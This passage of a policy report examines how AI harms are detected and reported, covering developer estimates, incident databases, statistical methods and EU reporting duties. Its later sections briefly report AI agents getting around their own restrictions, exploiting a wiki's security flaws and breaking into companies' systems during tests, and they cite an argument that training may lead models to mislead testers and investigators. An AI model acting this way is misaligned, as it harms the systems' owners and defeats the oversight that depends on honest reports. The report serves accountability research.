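| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

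To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined each kind of conversation in detail, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in ChatGPT's traffic. It called the results initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It also acknowledged the base-rate problem, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

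OpenAI did not publish the error rates of its detection method, and the true share of affected users depends heavily on them. Suppose 0.15% was the share of users the software flagged. If the software caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 445,000 people a week. If it made no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people a week. The published figure is consistent with both, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

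The estimates also describe the state of users rather than count incidents. Many of these users may have received a good answer, and the chatbot may have had nothing to do with their distress. Counting failures would require the number of bad responses. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide, but it did not give the rate before or after, so the fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

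Psychiatrists and psychologists checked part of the work by reviewing more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one, though they agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The review covered answers to selected difficult conversations, so it could not confirm how many users were in distress.

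Outsiders could not check that number either, because only OpenAI had the conversations. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel makes the same complaint about AI companies' usage reports, saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven collections of conversations that users agreed to share, with 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people. If OpenAI's weekly rates applied to this group, we would expect seven or eight users with signs of suicidal planning and three or four with signs of psychosis or mania. Those numbers are too small to confirm or refute OpenAI's estimates, and people who volunteer their chats may well not be typical of all users.

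### Failures that people notice first

Microsoft's incident records give a sense of how much automatic monitoring misses. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at the company between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. One reason is that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service.

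Most of these incidents were reliability faults. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 49.8% involved slow or degraded service, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or malfunctioning content filters. Reliability faults are comparatively easy for software to detect. For example, one monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. This helps explain why only 11.0% of the monitors' alerts were false, a far smaller share than in the base-rate example.

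By contrast, such a monitor records a wrong answer as a successful call, and Chen and colleagues note that users often have to report invalid output. People are therefore probably the first to report more than 38.3% of incidents that harm users. The study covers only detected incidents, so it cannot show how many went undetected. Human reports went to the wrong team more often than automatic alerts did, and the incidents people reported took longer to resolve.

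Users do not report every failure. Potts and Sudhof looked for signs of failure in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A Claude model labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure, a broad category that includes answers that miss the point of the question. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and in 9% the signs were mixed. The other 12% were plainly visible, for example because the user complained or corrected the answer.

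The 79% figure makes users look more passive than they are. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the transcript could not show an objection to the reply. In longer conversations the share of failures with no visible sign fell to 50%. Users may also have complained in ways that a transcript does not record. Still, even in longer conversations, a developer that relied on overt complaints would miss at least half of the failures. The missed failures likely include some of the worst errors, because a user who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to complain.

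Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four more recent models and found substantially fewer failures, though most were still invisible. But each conversation had only one prompt and one answer, so the test could not show whether users have become quicker to object.

### What developers cannot see

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its developer may have a complete record of the conversation but no record of what followed. The user may take the medicine, fall ill and never mention it to the chatbot. A hospital then has a record of the poisoning, perhaps with no reference to AI, and neither organisation can connect the poisoning to the conversation from its own data. Tamkin and colleagues list as a basic limit of Clio that it covers conversations but not their effects. OpenAI's estimates also do not show what happened to the people whose messages suggested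 suicidal intent.

Developers also cannot review some customers' traffic. Tamkin and colleagues excluded certain trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements even from safety investigations. Microsoft's staff do not review flagged content from customers approved for modified monitoring. Automatic filters can still act on a zero-retention customer's live traffic, but the developer cannot search that customer's past conversations when it learns of a new kind of failure. Anthropic's 2026 pilot left out all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so its results provide little information about the many products that other companies build on Claude.

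Developers see the least when other people run open-weight models on their own hardware, because the developer receives no logs. NVIDIA, whose published framework Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, watermarks its models' outputs so that software can later identify their source. A watermark could link a harmful output to an NVIDIA model, but the prompt and the rest of the conversation would remain with whoever ran the copy, if that person saved them.

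## Reports from users, victims and public databases

Harm that happens outside the chat window is visible mainly to users, their families, bystanders and the journalists who talk to them. Their reports are the main evidence of AI failures that doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation. When these reports become public at all, it is usually through news articles, which a few public databases collect.

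### How four databases turn news into records

The AI Incident Database depends on submissions. Its founder, Sean McGregor, recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) beginning work on it in 2018 because AI, unlike aviation, had no shared record of its accidents. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. But Mengesha and colleagues report that a small group of 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions (84%), and that most of these contributors simply pass on articles they come across.

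Editors then decide whether AI mattered to the event. The test in Atherton and McGregor's guide is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, if a company's AI project leaks staff records because of an ordinary access-control failure, editors leave the story out. They attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' notices about the same event to the existing record. One copy of the database held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, nearly five per incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted just over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1,618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

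The OECD's monitor finds its material automatically in news articles. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's description of its method, about 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to each new one, and a model checks whether any describes the same event.

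By mid-September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Part of the difference comes from hazards, duplicates and articles about general trends that describe no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates and general-trend articles in the monitor than in the database.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is an independent public collection that also takes submissions. Its scope is wider because its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers public events that cause or "potentially" cause harm. Users can filter its spreadsheet by location, industry and technology. It arranges entries by the year its editors added them, which may differ from the year of the event. It had more than 1,000 entries, according to an older description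 reposted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

The fourth, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model classifies 1,600 incidents from the database by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker therefore has the same gaps as the database, and a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

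The severity ratings deserve particular caution. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model did at least as well as the reviewers on all five classifications, but only after the team revised its instructions using the same ten incidents. A larger test on new incidents has yet to confirm the result.

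### What never reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe two extremes in how likely an event is to enter a database. If an American chatbot produces something shocking, the screenshot spreads and the company issues a statement, so the event is very likely to be recorded. But if a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, individual applicants may not have the money to sue, and journalists may not notice. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

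Whether an incident gets reported also depends on the type of system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. A deepfake of a politician is made for the public to see, while usually only one person sees a wrong answer about a medicine.

Self-harm cases show how large the gap can be. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American chatbot cases in 2025 and got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend articles. Of the 12 AI Incident Database entries mentioned earlier, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general accounts. Two of the general accounts, including OpenAI's own statement about its users, supplied nearly all of the thousands of cases that the 12 entries were estimated to represent. The researchers also estimated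 from usage data that a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million American conversations that year. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the databases contain individual accounts of only a tiny fraction of these conversations.

News reports also leave out facts an investigator needs. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown developer. An article about a scam on Facebook will name Facebook, but the victim cannot know which tool made the fake video. The AI Incident Database tried to fill such gaps by recording responses from developers and deployers. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and found that the database had received very few official responses. They used the articles to study how companies,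 governments and the public react to AI harm, for which news is a much better source.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

Reports to the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 produced more incidents than the whole of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that this partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Three quantities multiply to produce the number of reported incidents:

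reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that use of a product doubles, each use becomes half as dangerous, and the share of harms that journalists cover rises by half. The number of reported incidents rises by 50% (2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5), even though the product has become safer to use.

The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. To help correct for the overall growth in AI journalism, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. These shares don't measure how much AI is used, and they can change when the number of injuries doesn't. For example, more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share of coverage about incidents.

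How fast the editors work also affects the count. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (2025) covers 101 new record IDs. The roundup for the following three months (2026) has 108, some for much older events, including one from 2020. The figure for May to July 2026 was 148. Old cases keep arriving, so totals for past years change, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The latest year's total therefore always looks lower than it will later. When editors cannot establish when a harm happened, they may use the date of the lawsuit, which can move a 2024 harm into 2026.

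### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues designed their classification framework to deal with these difficulties. They identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Analysts count different things under the same name | Define a precise question first |
| A more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
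| Missing data passes for absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and give no answer if it is too weak |
| Totals depend heavily on reporting bias | Compare two periods, so that a constant bias cancels out |

Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, and the amount of use serves as the denominator when measuring harm. An analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements where they exist and combinations of partial sources or expert judgement where they don't. If the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

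A problem gets one of four labels based on the trends in exposure and harm per exposure. It is "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall.

The main worked example returns to chatbots and self-harm. Exposure here means conversations in which American users seek support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

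| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The label is "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave "mitigating" 58.6% of the weight, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

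This result depends more on developers' data than it appears to. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure by multiplying the number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Because the user numbers and the 0.15% appear in both estimates, they largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% is essentially OpenAI's test results, weighted by the number of conversations each month.

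OpenAI also ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations. The share of bad responses was probably lower in ordinary ones, which would make 4 million too high. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, because Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. They acknowledge that these are simplifying assumptions. Separating harm from exposure is still the right approach, but outsiders cannot yet do it for chatbots without using the developer's numbers.

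The framework supports a firmer conclusion for automated vehicles because companies must report certain crashes to the US government. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven grew faster, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a classification for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how many attempts they make and most failed attacks go unreported.

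### Estimating what two lists both missed

Even without usage data, researchers can compare two incomplete lists of the same kind of event to estimate roughly how many events are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method to disease registers.

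Suppose one database lists 120 incidents of a certain kind, another lists 90, and 30 appear in both. The second list contains 30 of the first list's 120, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, its 90 entries imply a total of 360:

estimated total = (120 × 90) / 30 = 360

Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents, so an estimated half of all incidents are on neither list.

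The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists built from news violate this because both are likely to include a widely covered incident, and neither will include one that journalists missed. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened and journalists covered 360 of them. If one database picked up a random third of the covered incidents and the other a random quarter, they would list 120 and 90 and share about 30. The method would then estimate a total of 360 incidents, which is only the number that made the news. Lists of the same sizes drawn independently from all 1,000 incidents would have shared about 11.

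Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same sources, so an estimate of total incidents from these two would probably be too low. The MIT tracker would be useless as a second list because every incident in it comes from the AI Incident Database. Hospital records or complaints to a consumer agency would work better because cases can enter them without news coverage.

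Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If an analyst misses ten of the 30 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to (120 × 90) / 20 = 540. Such mistakes are easy to make because the OECD often splits one story into several entries.

### Finding an unusual pattern without usage data

Drug regulators have a similar problem, since they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each medicine. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm with the share for all other products. Here is an invented example for chatbots:

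| | Reports of self-harm | Other reports | All reports | Share about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |

The ratio is 20% / 5% = 4, meaning self-harm makes up four times as large a share of reports about chatbot A as of reports about its competitors. The calculation does not use the number of users, so popularity alone does not give a chatbot a high ratio.

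A ratio of 4 is a good reason to read the 40 reports and ask the developer for data, but it doesn't show that chatbot A causes self-harm. A lawsuit against its developer may have prompted other families to come forward. The chatbot may attract lonely or distressed people who would have been at risk anyway. The 40 reports may also be repeated accounts of a few cases.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the harm. If chatbot A's developer fixes a billing fault and the other reports fall from 160 to 60, self-harm makes up 40% of the total and the ratio doubles to 8, even though no more people have been harmed. If every chatbot fails in the same way, their shares will be similar and the ratio will stay near 1, so a regulator who looks only for high ratios will miss the problem.

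The immediate obstacle to using the ratio for AI is that it needs many reports that name the product. The OECD's monitor recorded three individual self-harm cases in a year, far too few for the calculation. Reports would have to come directly from the people affected.

### A channel that bypasses the developer

Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to the developer but has few other places to report the harm. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but it records publicly documented allegations. Its editors may accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. A person who does not want to publish a medical or family matter therefore has no obvious way to report it there. The databases are also not built to handle private complaints in bulk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology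 noted, in a summary of its 2024 report on the subject, that they relied on volunteers and irregular donations.

The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University made the case for independent reporting in an October 2026 memo to New York State, whose new AI law covers only developers of the most expensively trained models. In their summary, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that training cost is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. They would instead look at how much it does on its own, where it operates and which tools it can use. For example, a cheaply trained model can do a lot of damage if it has access to a company's bank account.

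Their strongest argument concerns open-weight models. The developers of these models receive no logs, so reports have to come from everyone involved in putting the models to use. In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The owners of the infected machines would be the ones to notice such an attack, much as Hugging Face independently discovered the intrusion from OpenAI's test.

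Matias and Zhang also argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, can encourage them to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to minimise this. If so, evidence from people outside the system becomes more valuable, although they may also miss a subtle deception. Because New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang propose that the state make reporting cheaper and require strong standards on conflicts of interest. They say it also needs common standards for describing and analysing incidents, because reports will be unreliable without them.

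Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want an independent body to receive compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public. As a warning, they cite a voluntary reporting system in healthcare that missed incidents and produced data researchers could not compare. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national hub, partly because a whistleblower at an AI company had no clear place to report concerns.

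McGregor advises starting with security incidents, because governments already have procedures for collecting these and companies object less. This may be politically realistic, but it would postpone the cases that most need an outside channel, such as a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice, because people don't report those as security incidents.

Public reporting faces three serious objections, and volume is the easiest to quantify. ChatGPT alone had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If one in 100,000 filed a report each week, there would be 8,500 weekly reports, whereas the AI Incident Database added 148 records in three months. Language models could do much of the sorting. When Mengesha and colleagues asked a model and several people whether chatbot incidents matched a question, the model agreed with the people slightly more than they agreed with one another, though the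 test was too small to prove much.

A well-designed form can improve the quality of reports. Most users don't know the model version or the hidden instructions, but they can give the product, the date and time, and a copy of the conversation. Verifying reports is much harder. A model can classify a report but can't confirm that the event took place. Anyone can now use a chatbot to write hundreds of plausible complaints about a competitor, and such a campaign would raise the competitor's proportional reporting ratio. A body that receives public reports should therefore treat them as leads and publish counts only with a warning that the reports are unverified.

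An investigator will usually need the developer's log to verify a serious report. The form could ask for permission to request the log, and if the developer deletes logs after 30 days, a report that arrives within days leaves time to do so. Requesting the log conflicts with anonymity, because a developer may be unable to find the conversation without an account name or an exact time. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's slides for a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, recommends a channel that removes identifying details so that engineers and whistleblowers can report without fear of retaliation. A channel could let people choose between anonymity and a log request, or keep their details confidential and ask again before passing them on.

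## What European Union law requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report certain failures to the authorities, whereas public databases rely on voluntary reports. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps doctors reach a diagnosis. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of December 2026, only Article 55 has much practical effect.

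### The harms and deadlines in Article 73

Both duties depend on the term "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
3. a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
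4. serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition a good deal, so harm can count if a tool misreads a scan and the doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment. But Sidhu and colleagues note that near misses do not count. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. For example, a blackout that engineers repair within hours may not be "irreversible".

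The provider of the high-risk system has to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If nobody knows where it occurred, the Commission's draft guidance points to the deployer's place of business, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the current text, gives three time limits:

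- **2 days** for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024) explains the second term as a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for any other serious incident.

A provider that cannot establish the facts in time may send an incomplete report and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take measures, which can include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rule on changes applies only to the system's provider, so if the system runs on another company's model, that company may update or retire the model in the meantime.

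Some reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus, amended the Act to introduce this route, mainly for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. For example, if OpenAI sold a CV-screening product built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. The AI Office would then pass the information to the authority in the country where OpenAI or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

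### Why a provider that does not look may never have to report

The provider must report an incident immediately once it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Even if the provider has not yet established this, it must report within 2, 10 or 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

Suppose the provider of a CV-screening tool learns on 1 June that the tool has rejected nearly every applicant over 50 at one employer, which may be unlawful discrimination. If its engineers find on 4 June that the tool probably marked applicants down for their age, the provider must report immediately. If they are still investigating on 16 June, the provider must report anyway.

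But a provider that never compares rejection rates by age may never become aware of the problem, in which case the 15-day reporting period never begins. Article 73 therefore gives a cautious company a reason not to audit its tool. An audit may uncover something that leads to a report, an investigation and perhaps a recall, while a competitor that does not audit keeps selling.

Under the definition, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that knows about the harm could argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident. The rule for deaths is stricter because the provider has to report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship.

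Article 72 is the Act's main counter to providers' incentive not to look for problems. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written monitoring plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. A provider that never looked would therefore breach Article 72 even if it never breached Article 73. How much this helps depends on the plan. The Act prescribes no method of analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues observe, and the omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, a provider could write a plan that tracks crashes and complaints but would not reveal that its tool rejects older applicants.

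A provider can also learn of a serious incident from a deployer. Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. When they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer must itself report under Article 73. This is probably why Article 73 mentions both the provider's and the deployer's awareness. But in the CV example, the employer would have to notice the pattern itself, and it has no more reason to look for it than the provider does.

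### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

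Article 55 does not give a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills this gap. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer that has not signed still has to comply with Article 55 but can argue about what counts as undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines, which compare with those of Article 73 as follows:

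| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of the model |
| Main recipient | National authority, or the AI Office in some cases | AI Office |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
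| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | Complete report, no fixed date | Update every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |

The Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so they have the same weakness as Article 73. Under the Code, developers should therefore look beyond their own logs, at news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They should also make it easy for users and for companies that build on the model to report problems.

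The Commission has written a separate template for each duty. The draft form for high-risk systems deals with the failure of a particular product. It has five main sections and is meant to give authorities across the EU comparable data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The template for models supports the Code, which requires much more detail about how the failure happened. The developer has to report the dates, the harm and the chain of events, and supply a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A developer can hardly produce this analysis if it has already deleted the logs.

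Reports under the Code should also include patterns from the developer's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. This data can therefore reach the AI Office, but only as background to a report about actual harm. According to act legal, one practical flaw in the template is that it has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

### What applies in December 2026

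The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include the deployer's duty in Article 26(5) and the requirement to keep logs for at least six months.

Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the page that introduced the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, and that date formally still applies. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So probably no company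 has to file an Article 73 report in December 2026. A CV-screening product on sale today could stay exempt for years if its design doesn't change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but still appears not to have finalized it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that no final version had appeared by summer 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact, and three of those choices were provisional.

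Article 55, by contrast, has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into line. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned how developers monitor their models after release.

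Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reporting. But Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, also appears to require reports of serious incidents.

### The reports known so far

Only one formal report seems to be publicly known. On 7 September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The case concerned DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.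 It is unclear from ABC Color's account whether the agents were working for customers or for OpenAI itself. The spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was on time.

Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have been obliged to file its serious incident report. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so the case would have to qualify as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category. A developer that has signed the Code may therefore report events that the law does not clearly require it to.

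Article 2(8) excludes research and testing from the AI Act before a company puts a system or model on the market, although tests in real-world conditions remain covered. It is debatable whether this exclusion applies to a test that was supposed to stay in an isolated environment but reached the outside world. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an OpenAI test, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

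The Commission heard about that test anyway. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests, in which Claude models broke into three companies' systems. Both briefings came before the AI Office could fine anyone, which suggests that large developers will share some information without the threat of a penalty. But they are weak evidence that developers would report less visible failures, since both companies were about to face publicity.

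### A death at a clinic

Suppose it is March 2029 and all the postponed rules apply. A clinic uses a diagnostic tool that a small company built on a large developer's model. On 1 March the tool rates a patient's heart scan as normal, the doctor sends him home, and he dies two days later. A review at the clinic on 20 March finds that the scan showed clear signs of disease. The clinic informs the tool maker the next day.

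Each organisation holds part of the record. The clinic has the patient's file, the tool maker has the tool's output and software version, and the model developer has the request and the reply but no information showing that the patient died.

Article 26(5) requires the clinic to tell the tool maker and the authorities. Because the tool is a medical device, Article 73(10) limits the tool maker's reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights. The tool maker must instead report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which also allows at most 10 days. Since it learned of the death on 21 March, its report is due by 31 March. If the tool turned out to miss heart disease far more often in women than in men, the possible discrimination would require a separate report under Article 73.

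The model developer must report to the AI Office under Article 55 if its model contributed to the death, and the Code gives it 10 days from learning of the model's involvement. But neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the developer. If the developer deletes requests after 30 days, it will delete the one from 1 March on 31 March, the day the tool maker's report is due. The developer could still have preserved it if asked on 21 March, but might not be able to if asked only after the tool maker had finished its report.

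The tool maker can complain to the Commission through a dedicated channel if it suspects that the developer has broken its obligations, for example by withholding technical information owed to companies that build on its model. Otherwise, the medical device authority may receive a report without the developer's logs, and the AI Office may receive one without the patient's file. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no EU body has a mandate to consolidate the reports filed under Articles 73 and 55. Medical device reports add a third route.

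If the same death happened in December 2026, the tool maker would have to file the same reports, and so would the model developer if its model had been released since August 2025. But the AI Act would not yet require the clinic to tell the tool maker what had happened.

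## What United States law and federal policy require developers to report

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Operators of automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the federal government, but developers of models such as ChatGPT and Claude have no comparable federal duty. A California law requires developers to report some incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover only extreme failures. Federal agencies have published a much broader definition of what is worth reporting, but companies don't have to follow it.

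### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The act does not require deployers to report.

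The act's term for a reportable event is "critical safety incident". The statute, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

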